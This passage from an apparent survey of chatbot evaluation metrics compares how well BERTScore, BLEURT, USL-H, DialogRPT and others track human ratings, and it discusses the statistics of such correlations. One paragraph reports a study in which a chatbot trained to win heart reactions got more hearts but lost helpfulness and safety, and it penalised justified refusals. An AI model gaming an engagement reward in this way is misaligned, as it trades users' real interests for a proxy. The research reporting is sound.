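Each turn had about 3.4 candidates on average, so random guessing would find a good one at least 29% of the time. The updown ranker did no better than that. With only 89 test cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the order of width, depth and the two classifiers could be due to chance. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the number of answers a comment gets on Reddit depends more on readers' opinions than on its quality.

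Neither study tested the ensemble. Yeh and colleagues, who describe DialogRPT as an ensemble, found that its turn-level correlations with human ratings ranged from slightly negative to above 0.5 across other datasets.

### Learning from a chatbot's own users

*EnDex* (2022) describes a metric for how engaging a reply is, trained on about 80,000 Reddit posts. It uses votes and reply counts, adjusted for the popularity of the discussion, along with the emotion and detail in people's answers. Upvotes were the weakest signal. This metric too needed artificial bad replies, such as damaged or generic ones, to supplement the feedback. Adding them to the training data raised its Pearson correlation with human ratings on one dataset from 0.397 to 0.597, but USL-H still did better on that dataset, at 0.688.

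In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) used conversations between chatbots and their users instead of Reddit data. They trained BERT to predict how a user will react to a reply. The target is the sentiment of the user's next message, on a scale from −3 to 3, plus 1 if the user continues the conversation. If the user responds "What is wrong with you?", for instance, the chatbot's reply gets a low target. No annotator has to rate the replies, though the sentiment model needed labelled training data.

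They compared this metric with a model trained on annotators' judgements of whether each reply was appropriate. These are the Spearman correlations with human judgements of single replies:

| Training signal | Alexa users | Paid testers | Written chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgements | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| User sentiment | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| User sentiment and stopping | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

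The annotators' judgements worked best on the kind of conversation they came from, while the users' reactions worked better on the other two kinds. None of the correlations is high, but those for RUBER, BERT-RUBER and PONE were all near zero on the same replies. The sentiment model used the sound of the user's voice as well as the words. A text-only version was less reliable because it classified a plain "no" to a yes-or-no question as negative.

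Users and outside annotators also disagree about what a good conversation is. Ghazarian and colleagues averaged the annotators' judgements over each conversation and found a Pearson correlation of only 0.16 with the user's rating. The average sentiment of the user's messages had a correlation of 0.38 with that rating. Part of the problem may be the users' ratings, which *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) found too noisy to identify bad conversations reliably.

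Most users give no explicit feedback, and their silence is hard to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a reply without a click or a copy isn't necessarily bad, since some replies are less likely to prompt a reaction. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and gaze instead, which raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64% in a small study with 59 participants. On a larger scale, *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on users' reactions in real chats match or beat conventional ones.

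The choice of reaction to predict matters a lot when a developer uses the predictions to select replies. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) generated 20 candidates for each turn and kept the one with the best predicted reaction. When the target was any answer from the user, which is close to DialogRPT's width, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Crowd workers liked these replies no better than the chatbot's usual ones. When the target was a joyful answer of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5%, and the workers preferred the selected replies to the usual ones by 9.5 percentage points.

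Positive reactions can mislead too. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about 1 message in 1,000. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. This strong system-level result validates the model only as a predictor of hearts, not as a measure of quality. The model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely react to them with hearts. When Han and colleagues trained the chatbot to score highly on the model, hearts rose by up to 28% in a live test, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When they pushed this training too far, the chatbot kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

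## How the metrics compare on the same human-rated datasets

Phy and colleagues tested USL-H on one set of replies, Gao and colleagues tested DialogRPT on another, and the original tests of BERTScore and BLEURT included no dialogue. Comparing correlations from such different tests is a poor way to judge which metric is better. In 2021, Yeh and colleagues therefore ran 23 metrics, including these four, on the same ten datasets of human ratings.

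### The ten datasets

Most datasets are named after the study that collected the ratings and the source of the conversations. USR-PersonaChat, for instance, is the PersonaChat half of Mehri and Eskenazi's ratings. ConvAI2 is a modified version of PersonaChat, and EmpatheticDialogue contains conversations about emotional experiences. DSTC6 and DSTC9 come from the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a series of research competitions.

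| Dataset | Rated items | Average context, in words | Source of the replies | Reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR-TopicalChat | 300 | 236 | Transformer | Yes |
| USR-PersonaChat | 240 | 98 | Transformer, LSTM, memory network | Yes |
| GRADE-ConvAI2 | 600 | 23 | Transformer, DialoGPT, two rankers | Yes |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | 300 | 25 | Transformer, ranker | Yes |
| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue | 300 | 28 | Transformer, ranker | Yes |
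| DSTC6 | 40,000 | 31 | LSTM systems, on Twitter conversations | Yes |
| PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog | 600 | 12 | LSTM, people | No |
| HolisticEval-DailyDialog | 200 | 14 | LSTM | No |
| FED | 500 | 87 | Meena, Mitsuku | No |
| DSTC9 | 2,200 | 232 | Strong chatbots of 2020, including PLATO and DialoGPT | No |

(LSTMs and memory networks are older kinds of neural network. The Transformer is the design behind BERT and GPT-2, though the Transformers here are much smaller. A ranker picks an existing reply. Meena is a Google chatbot and Mitsuku an older, prize-winning one.)

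The two USR sets also seem to contain one human reply per context. The 300 Topical-Chat items would be five of the six replies to each context, with the original human reply used as the reference.

In FED and DSTC9, the context is a conversation with the chatbot itself, while in the other sets people wrote the context and the chatbot supplied only the last turn. DSTC9 has ratings of whole conversations only. FED also has ratings of single turns, and *xDial-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) lists it as 375 single turns and 125 conversations.

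Yeh and colleagues oversimplify slightly by treating the ratings as overall quality in every dataset except HolisticEval-DailyDialog, where people judged only whether the reply was coherent with the context. The three GRADE sets have a single rating per reply, which Zhang and colleagues use as a rating of relevance, and the name of the PredictiveEngage data file suggests that its ratings measure engagement.

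### Turn-level results

The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings of single replies. An asterisk marks values that are *not* significant at the 5% level. The last column shows the highest value of any metric in the study. BERTScore, BLEURT and METEOR need a reference, so they have no results on the last three sets.

| Dataset | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT | DialogRPT | USL-H | Highest |
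|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR-TopicalChat | 0.391 | 0.325 | 0.261 | 0.105* | 0.340 | USR, 0.423 |
| USR-PersonaChat | 0.271 | 0.122* | 0.054* | −0.083* | 0.523 | USL-H, 0.523 |
| GRADE-ConvAI2 | 0.181 | 0.224 | 0.120 | 0.158 | 0.457 | GRADE, 0.571 |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | 0.010* | 0.100* | 0.133 | 0.037* | 0.093* | DEB, 0.363 |
| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue | 0.055* | 0.033* | 0.051* | 0.203 | 0.235 | DEB, 0.395 |
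| DSTC6 | 0.323 | 0.337 | 0.294 | 0.155 | 0.179 | BERTScore, 0.337 |
| PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog | | | | 0.533 | 0.699 | USL-H, 0.699 |
| HolisticEval-DailyDialog | | | | 0.332 | 0.537 | HolisticEval, 0.764 |
| FED, single turns | | | | −0.086* | 0.189 | DynaEval, 0.323 |

USL-H is the best of the four. Its correlations with human ratings average 0.30 over the six datasets with references, compared with 0.19 for BERTScore, 0.15 for BLEURT and 0.10 for DialogRPT. METEOR, which dates from 2005, averages 0.21, so neither BERTScore nor BLEURT improved on it on these datasets. USR and GRADE also average 0.30, and DEB has the highest average of any single metric, at 0.33.

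The correlations behind these averages vary widely between datasets. No metric ranks first on more than two of the nine datasets. BERTScore has the highest correlation on DSTC6, but its correlation is indistinguishable from zero on three others.

### Why USL-H gets 0.699 on one DailyDialog set and 0.093 on another

USL-H was trained on DailyDialog, and three of the sets use DailyDialog contexts. Its correlation is 0.699 on the first, 0.537 on the second and 0.093 on the third. The other metrics show that the cause isn't peculiar to USL-H:

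| Metric | PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog | GRADE-DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|
| USL-H | 0.699 | 0.093* |
| USR | 0.640 | 0.057* |
| GRADE | 0.622 | 0.253 |
| DEB | 0.580 | 0.363 |
| DialogRPT | 0.533 | 0.037* |

Eleven metrics ran on both sets, and all eleven did worse on the second.

The main difference is probably in the replies. PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog mixes human replies with those of an LSTM, which are often dull or irrelevant. A metric can get a high correlation there just by telling the two sources apart, and USL-H's sensibleness model and DialogRPT's classifier both learned to recognise real human replies. In GRADE-DailyDialog, the replies come from a Transformer and a ranker. Their replies are closer in quality, and the ranker's are fluent human sentences even when they don't fit the conversation.

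The first set also has one message of context, while the second has two, and USL-H's sensibleness model was trained with only the previous message as context. But GRADE-ConvAI2 also has two messages, and USL-H reached 0.457 there, so the extra message can't explain most of the drop. GRADE-ConvAI2's replies come from four chatbots instead of two, which probably gives them a wider range of quality.

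### Metrics do best near their training data

USR comes first on its own Topical-Chat ratings, and GRADE on one of its own three sets. The most extreme case is HolisticEval, which uses GPT-2 and a model that detects contradictions to score coherence, fluency and consistency. Its correlation is 0.764 on the ratings that its developers collected, but only between −0.12 and 0.37 on the other eight sets. (Yeh and colleagues had to leave out a fourth part, response diversity, because it requires access to the chatbot.)

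They suggest three reasons for this home advantage. The metric's developers may have trained it on the same kind of conversation, designed it around problems they saw in that data, or tuned its settings on that data. The first is legitimate, and a developer can often reproduce it by training the metric on conversations like those of the new chatbot. The other two inflate the published correlation.

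Training a metric on the same kind of conversations it is tested on doesn't guarantee a good result, though. USL-H, BERT-RUBER and PONE were all trained on DailyDialog, and their correlations on GRADE-DailyDialog were 0.093, 0.128 and 0.163. Such training isn't always necessary, either. Deep AM-FM, which compares the reply's meaning and fluency with the reference's, was trained on Twitter and had its best result, 0.295, on the Twitter conversations of DSTC6, but BERTScore did better there without any training on Twitter.

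Newer metrics show the same pattern. UniEval is a language model with about 800 million parameters that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply, and its dialogue training data came from Topical-Chat. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) found a Kendall's tau between UniEval's scores and overall ratings of 0.487 on Topical-Chat and 0.349 on DailyDialog. *DRE* tested UniEval on different replies and reports Spearman correlations of 0.290 on Topical-Chat, 0.131 on PersonaChat and 0.069 on DailyDialog++.

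### Weak and strong chatbots

Reference matching can work when the bad replies are very bad. METEOR did well on USR-TopicalChat and DSTC6, where the chatbots were simple, and poorly on the GRADE sets, where the chatbots were better. Yeh and colleagues explain that a weak chatbot often produces irrelevant words, which seldom occur in any reference. Judging a stronger chatbot's reply requires a metric that accounts for what the reply means in its context.

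USR-PersonaChat doesn't fit this account well. Its chatbots were simple too, yet none of BERTScore, BLEURT and ROUGE-L correlated significantly with human ratings. This may be because PersonaChat speakers often introduce new facts about their characters, so a good reply can easily mention a different fact from the one in the reference.

The paper also says that BERTScore and BLEURT evaluate the stronger chatbots better than metrics that count matching words, but the advantage is slight. Across the three GRADE sets, the average Spearman correlation is 0.12 for BERTScore, 0.10 for both BLEURT and BLEU-4, and 0.08 for METEOR.

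A second comparison separates replies that a model generated from those that it retrieved:

| Metric | Generated replies | Retrieved replies |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.185 | 0.186 |
| BLEURT | 0.147 | 0.093 |
| DialogRPT | −0.067 | 0.001* |
| USL-H | 0.161 | 0.330 |
| USR | 0.149 | 0.415 |
| GRADE | 0.314 | 0.428 |

USR did far better on retrieved replies, although its developers had warned that it might fail on exactly those. A likely explanation is that people wrote the retrieved replies, so their main fault is not fitting the context, which is what USR's retrieval scores look for. Generated replies can go wrong in more ways. Yeh and colleagues suggest instead that generated replies are longer and more complex. (USL-H's figure for generated replies needs some caution, because the paper prints the same Pearson and Spearman values for MAUDE, which may be a copying error.)

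The column for generated replies matters more for current use, since nearly all chatbots now generate their replies. None of the four metrics reaches 0.2 in that column.

### Long contexts

Yeh and colleagues also grouped the replies by context length. Most reference-free metrics matched human ratings less closely as the context grew. Agreement with human ratings stayed about the same for USL-H, DEB and PredictiveEngage (a metric for how engaging a reply is), and improved for DialogRPT, HolisticEval and FED (a metric that shares its name with the dataset).

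Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the language models. The last three metrics rely on GPT-2 or its relative DialoGPT, while most of the others use BERT or RoBERTa and were trained on short conversations. They attribute USL-H's stability to its understandability classifier, which doesn't use the context. The sensibleness model probably contributes too, because if it reads only the previous message, the length of the earlier conversation can't affect it. For the same reason, USL-H would miss a reply that contradicts something said five turns earlier.

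The effect of context length is hard to separate from other differences between the datasets. Most metrics do poorly on FED, which has long contexts but also stronger chatbots. USR-TopicalChat's contexts are nearly three times as long as FED's, yet USR's correlation is 0.423 there and 0.117 on FED. Although DialogRPT improved with context length, its correlation on FED was slightly negative.

### Averaging the metrics

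The best overall result in the study came from a very simple method. Yeh and colleagues averaged the scores of all the metrics, including those with almost no correlation of their own. Over the six sets with references, this average has a mean Spearman correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for DEB, the best single metric. It came first on USR-TopicalChat and USR-PersonaChat, ahead of every metric by itself:

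| Dataset | Best single metric | Average of all metrics | Average of USR, GRADE, USL-H and DEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR-TopicalChat | 0.423 | 0.473 | 0.382 |
| USR-PersonaChat | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.495 |
| GRADE-ConvAI2 | 0.571 | 0.561 | 0.579 |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | 0.363 | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.387 |
| DSTC6 | 0.337 | 0.268 | 0.238 |

The best single metric differs on almost every dataset, and a developer with a new chatbot can't know in advance which it will be. Averaging the metrics avoids that choice and does only slightly worse than the best one, except on GRADE-DailyDialog, where the gap is larger. Averaging just four metrics works nearly as well, with a mean of 0.38.

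Averaging helps most when the metrics make different mistakes. Yeh and colleagues correlated the metrics' scores with each other and found two groups of similar metrics. One contained BERTScore, BLEURT and the word-counting metrics, and the other contained BERT-RUBER, PONE, GRADE and USL-H. Averaging two metrics from the same group therefore helps less than averaging one from each. A plain average also gives the most weight to the metrics whose scores vary most, unless the scores are on a common scale. That may be why adding DEB to GRADE lowered the correlation with human ratings on GRADE-ConvAI2 from 0.571 to 0.549.

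### Appropriateness and overall quality

HolisticEval-DailyDialog is the clearest test of appropriateness because its raters judged only coherence with the context. Metrics trained to tell real replies from mismatched ones do well: GRADE reaches 0.697, DEB 0.663, USR 0.645 and USL-H 0.537. DialogRPT reaches only 0.332, even with its human-like classifier. But an LSTM generated all the replies, so many of the incoherent ones were probably easy to spot.

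The FED raters judged eight qualities of single replies and ten of whole conversations. Where a metric has a separate score for a quality, Yeh and colleagues compared that score with the ratings for that quality. USL-H had the highest correlation for specificity, which suggests that its word-likelihood score measures detail. USL-H and USR also correlated well with ratings of how engaging a reply was.

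GRADE and USR agreed closely with the coherence ratings in HolisticEval-DailyDialog but did poorly on coherence in FED. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the two groups of raters understood the word differently, which is hard to check because the exact instructions for the HolisticEval ratings were not published. A simpler difference is that these FED ratings are for whole conversations, which can be incoherent even if every reply fits the message before it.

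The best evidence on how BERTScore tracks separate qualities comes from Mehri and Eskenazi. On PersonaChat, its correlation with "Maintains Context" was 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the coefficient and the model, and its correlation with interestingness was close to zero. On Topical-Chat, its correlation with interestingness was 0.32 to 0.37. A Topical-Chat reply that uses the supplied fact is likely to resemble the reference, which often uses it too, and raters are likely to find that reply interesting. BERTScore may therefore partly be detecting whether the reply mentions the fact.

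### Ranking whole chatbots

Averaging the scores over all of each chatbot's replies usually raises the correlations, as it did for USR on Topical-Chat. Most of the datasets have too few chatbots for these higher correlations to mean much: five in USR-TopicalChat, four each in USR-PersonaChat and GRADE-ConvAI2, and two in each of the other GRADE sets. Only DSTC6 and DSTC9 have more than five.

Yeh and colleagues list 11 chatbots for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9, but they seem to have swapped the numbers. A Pearson correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant with 11 chatbots, and about 0.44 with 20. They mark a correlation of 0.487 on DSTC6 as significant and one of 0.566 on DSTC9 as not significant, which makes sense only if DSTC6 has 20 chatbots and DSTC9 has 11.

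These are the DSTC6 results for single replies and for chatbots:

| Metric | Replies, Pearson | Chatbots, Pearson | Chatbots, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.369 | 0.671 | 0.265* |
| BLEURT | 0.326 | 0.213* | 0.426* |
| DialogRPT | 0.170 | 0.567 | 0.334* |
| USL-H | 0.217 | 0.811 | 0.298* |
| GRADE | 0.119 | 0.784 | 0.611 |
| Deep AM-FM | 0.326 | 0.817 | 0.674 |

BERTScore has the highest correlation with human ratings for single replies, but it ranks the chatbots poorly. GRADE is one of the weaker metrics on single replies and ranks the chatbots much better. Averaging a chatbot's scores across its replies removes random errors, which helps GRADE, but it can't remove a consistent bias toward one chatbot's style, such as short replies, because that affects every reply the chatbot gives. BERTScore may have such a bias here.

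BERTScore and USL-H both have a much higher Pearson than Spearman correlation with human ratings of chatbots. A few chatbots that are much better or worse than the rest could cause this gap, because Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme values. Spearman correlation is more relevant to a developer comparing two decent chatbots, because it depends only on how the chatbots are ranked.

On DSTC9, USL-H's correlation with the ratings of single conversations was 0.105, and DialogRPT's was 0.069. For whole chatbots, USL-H's Spearman correlation was 0.755 and DialogRPT's was 0.555, though DialogRPT's isn't statistically significant. FlowScore, which models how a conversation develops from turn to turn, did best at both levels, with 0.140 and 0.900. But on FED, which also has long conversations with strong chatbots, FlowScore's correlations were all close to zero.

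Competition organisers have been cautious about relying on such rankings. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) reports that the organisers scored entries in one part of the contest with METEOR, BERTScore and USR, but also collected human ratings throughout.

### Which versions the study used

Each of these correlations is for a particular version of a metric. Yeh and colleagues used the released models wherever they could, so USL-H is the version trained on DailyDialog, USR is the one trained on Topical-Chat, and DialogRPT is the ensemble. They had to train RUBER, BERT-RUBER and PONE themselves on DailyDialog.

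They don't name the exact BERTScore and BLEURT models they used. They list BERT as the basis of BLEURT, which rules out BLEURT-20. The choice among the older BLEURT models could greatly affect the results, since Google's software loads a tiny and very inaccurate one by default.

Yeh and colleagues probably ran the large version of BERTScore. Their system-level correlations on PersonaChat, 0.000 (Spearman) and 0.241 (Pearson), exactly match those Mehri and Eskenazi had found for that version. The base version, which Mehri and Eskenazi also tested, had correlations of 0.800 and 0.517. With only four chatbots, a few changes in their ranking produce a gap that size. For single replies, the two versions differed very little.

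The amount of context a metric reads can also affect how well it tracks human ratings. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that the original USR retrieval score used only the previous turn and had a Spearman correlation of 0.487 with the study's human ratings. A new implementation had a correlation of 0.403 with one turn of context and a significantly higher one with more turns. The released USR may therefore perform worse than the method could with more context.

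### Re-tests in 2025

The chatbots in all ten datasets date from 2020 or earlier. *Soda-Eval* (2024) describes those in FED as "arguably obsolete", and FED was among the harder sets in 2021. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) criticises the common datasets for using weak chatbots and for rating fluency and relevance, which modern chatbots rarely get wrong. It recommends testing coherence and common sense instead. Researchers have kept using the old ratings, partly because new ones are expensive. For example, *xDial-Eval* reuses the USR, GRADE and FED sets and adds machine translations into nine more languages.

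Two studies from 2025 retested some of the four metrics, but not BLEURT or USL-H, which seem to have had no comparable retest on replies from current chatbots.

Vasselli and colleagues tested DialogRPT, but on old replies, with Mehri and Eskenazi's Topical-Chat ratings and the 900 DailyDialog ratings that Zhao, Lala and Kawahara collected in 2020. They used the ensemble from the released software, which averages the scores of two classifiers, one trained to tell human replies from random ones and the other to tell human replies from machine-written ones.

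They also compared the parts of the formula with ratings of narrower qualities. These are the values of Kendall's tau:

| Part of DialogRPT | Human rating | DailyDialog | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | Overall quality | 0.016 | 0.184 |
| Three feedback rankers | Content | −0.008 | 0.156 |
| Human versus random | Relevance | 0.162 | 0.075 |
| Human versus machine | Naturalness | −0.082 | 0.120 |

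On DailyDialog, the classifier trained on random replies is the only part of DialogRPT with any visible relation to the ratings, and the full formula is no better than guessing. Vasselli and colleagues say this is probably because Reddit doesn't represent other kinds of conversation well, and because votes and answers are a poor substitute for the qualities that raters look for. They dropped DialogRPT from the rest of their study. UniEval did much better on the same replies, and prompting GPT-4 for a score did better still.

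DialogRPT's Kendall's tau on Topical-Chat is higher than the Spearman correlation of 0.105 it had in the 2021 study on nearly the same replies. Kendall's tau is usually the smaller of the two coefficients, so the gap would probably be wider if both studies had used the same one. Differences in how the two teams ran the metric may explain the gap.

*DRE* tested BERTScore and METEOR on 1,800 replies, 600 each from DailyDialog++, PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. GPT-4 wrote the replies for the last two, and native speakers revised them to sound more human. Three people then rated every reply for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and use of facts, and the average of the four ratings served as the overall score. The Spearman correlations were:

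| Metric | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.142 | 0.200 | 0.278 |
| BERTScore | 0.381 | 0.412 | 0.485 |

BERTScore's correlation on PersonaChat is more than three times its 2021 value of 0.122, but the test included deliberately wrong replies, like the adversarial ones in DailyDialog++. A reply on the wrong subject usually resembles the reference less than a suitable one does, so BERTScore can often distinguish the two. Current chatbots seldom change the subject like that, so the higher correlation doesn't mean BERTScore works better on them. The test also doesn't show whether BERTScore can distinguish a good reply from a slightly better one.

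BERTScore can even rate a plainly wrong reply almost as high as a relevant one, as an example in the same study shows. Someone asks about a weekend trip to Paris, and the reference reply is "Very good!" One reply describes visiting the Eiffel Tower and enjoying French food, while the other praises the Great Wall and Chinese food. On a scale from 0 to 5, BERTScore gave the first reply 1.2 and the second 0.98.

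## What a correlation with human ratings can and cannot show

In the 2021 comparison, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.337 on one dataset and close to zero on three others. Some of that variation comes from the metric, but a correlation also depends on how many replies were tested, how consistent the raters were, and how much the replies differed in quality.

### Sampling error

Suppose a metric has a Pearson correlation of 0.20 with the ratings of 100 replies. Another 100 replies from the same chatbots would give a different figure. To estimate how different, researchers often use the Fisher transformation, which turns *r* into a number *z* whose sampling error is roughly normal:

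$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.20 measured on 100 replies, Fisher's *z* is 0.203 and its standard error is 1/√97, or 0.102. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.203 ± 1.96 × 0.102, which converts back to a correlation between about 0.00 and 0.38. The true correlation could therefore be near zero or nearly twice the measured value. With 1,000 replies, the interval would run from 0.14 to 0.26.

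A correlation of 0.20 on 100 replies is just significant at the 5% level, which only means that a true correlation of zero is unlikely. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) calls significance in this sense "an extremely low bar". On the 40,000 replies of DSTC6, a correlation of 0.01 would be significant.

The Fisher interval assumes normally distributed scores and independent replies, but ratings from 1 to 5 aren't normally distributed, and several replies often share a context. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the correlation each time. The resulting interval reflects only the random variation in whatever is redrawn. For example, *LongEval* (2023) redraws the annotators. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*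 (2021) redraws the reference summaries as well as the other data, which widened the intervals for BERTScore. The choice of reference should add more error in chat, where another speaker could easily have given a quite different reply.

At system level, the samples are tiny because each chatbot is a single data point. With two chatbots, a metric that gave random scores would get a perfect correlation half the time. With four, a random ranking would be completely right 1 time in 24. Collecting more replies makes each chatbot's average more precise but doesn't add data points.

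### Comparing two metrics on the same replies

Now suppose a second metric reaches 0.30 on the same 100 replies. Its interval, 0.11 to 0.47, overlaps heavily with the first one's, but this doesn't settle whether it is better. Both metrics scored the same replies, so an unusually difficult batch would probably have lowered both correlations. Williams' test, which *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) uses to compare story metrics, allows for this. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the metrics' correlations with the ratings, and $r_{12}$ for their correlation with each other,

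$$t = (r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 - r_{12}^2 + 2r_1r_2r_{12}$$

If the two metrics correlate at 0.5 with each other, *t* is 1.03 and the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.30). If they correlate at 0.9, *t* is 2.34 and the difference is significant (*p* = 0.02). A paper therefore has to test the difference directly, since readers can't do so from a table of each metric's correlation with human ratings.

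Williams' test also assumes normally distributed data, as *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out. It often finds no single winner. The WMT translation conference counts a metric as a winner if no other metric significantly beats it. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) notes that nine metrics shared first place for Chinese-to-English in 2017.

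A non-significant difference doesn't show that two raters or metrics are equally good. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* concludes from Williams' tests that human and LLM judgements are "statistically indistinguishable", but it used only 20 test dialogues, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

### Noisy ratings

Even a perfect metric would not reach a correlation of 1, because human ratings contain noise. The reliability *R* is the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. If the noise is random, it weakens the correlation as follows:

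$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

This is the attenuation formula for a program that always gives the same reply the same score. With *R* = 0.5, a perfect metric would have an observed correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71. A metric with an observed correlation of 0.40 would have a true correlation of 0.40 / √0.5, or about 0.57.

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the same ceiling and a way to check it. Two independent groups of raters should correlate at *R*, which is lower than the ceiling of √*R* because both groups are noisy and a perfect metric is not. When Cumlin split the raters in four datasets of speech, music and films into halves, the correlation between the halves was always within 0.04 of the prediction. For the emotional intensity of music it was 0.50, which gives a ceiling of 0.71.

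Averaging over more raters raises the reliability. If single raters correlate at $R_1$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* of them:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

Papers report "human agreement" in several ways, and the figures differ even for the same raters. With four raters whose scores correlate at 0.5, the expected correlations are:

| Comparison | Correlation |
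|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.50 |
| One rater with the average of the other three | 0.61 |
| Average of two raters with the average of the other two | 0.67 |
| Perfect metric with one rater | 0.71 |
| Perfect metric with the average of all four | 0.89 |

So a metric with a correlation of 0.55 with the average rating is above the first figure but still far below its ceiling. If the correlation of 0.709 between pairs of volunteers is correct, one volunteer should correlate at about 0.79 with the average of the other three, and a perfect metric at 0.95 with the average of all four. USL-H's 0.702 should be compared with these two figures rather than with 0.709.

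The formula can also estimate the correlation between single raters from the correlation between groups. In the 2016 Twitter test, the two groups of volunteers' ratings had a correlation of 0.948, which implies about 0.61 between single volunteers, close to what Mehri and Eskenazi found for their own raters.

### When noise makes a program look human

If human raters barely agree with each other, a program can match their level of agreement without being any good. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) treats an AI judge as comparable to a human rater on a given quality if the intervals for human–human and judge–human correlation overlap. They overlap for seven of eight qualities, including the handling of accents, where the human raters correlated at only 0.08. The judge was clearly worse on audio clarity, where the human raters correlated at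 0.47.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, therefore recommend separating the items by how far people agreed on them. They had an older Claude model judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task that five people had done for each pair. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

| Items | Between people | Model with human majority |
|---|---|---|
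| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model looks as good as a person. The human figures in the lower rows are extreme partly because the items were selected by how much people agreed on them, but the 0.83 still shows that the model makes mistakes on items that people found clear.

Comparing two different coefficients can also mislead. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) compare a kappa of 0.654 between two people with Spearman correlations of 0.601 and 0.564 between GPT-4.1-mini and each of them, and call the gap small. Kappa measures exact agreement beyond chance and Spearman measures agreement in ranking, so the size of the gap means little.

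### Consistent raters who disagree with other raters

Correcting for noise can't fix ratings that consistently measure something other than the intended quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowd workers for qualities such as coherence. The same LLM judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers' ratings.

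Both groups were internally consistent, with reliabilities of about 0.8, so random noise doesn't explain the difference. The experts' own average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge wasn't simply too weak. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with which system had written the summary, which made them useless for comparing systems. The experts had seen each other's scores before their second round, which probably raised their agreement. These ratings are of summaries rather than chat replies, but few dialogue datasets have two groups of raters for the same replies, so a similar split could easily go unnoticed.

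### Mixing very bad and good replies

A correlation also depends on the range of quality in the test. Here are eight invented replies, four bad and four good:

| | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Good replies | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| | 5.0 | 0.7 |

Over all eight replies, the metric's Pearson correlation with human ratings is 0.80 and its Spearman correlation is 0.76. Among the four good replies, both are exactly 0. The metric separates good replies from bad ones, which is useful for catching failures, but it is no use to a developer whose chatbot produces only good replies.

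In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, adding artificial data for two basic sanity checks raised every metric's correlation with human ratings. In Cumlin's speech example, a quality model correlated with ratings at 0.873 over all recordings but at 0.392 on those with bursts of distortion. The ratings of those recordings were noisier, which limited the possible correlation to 0.701, but this explains only part of the drop.

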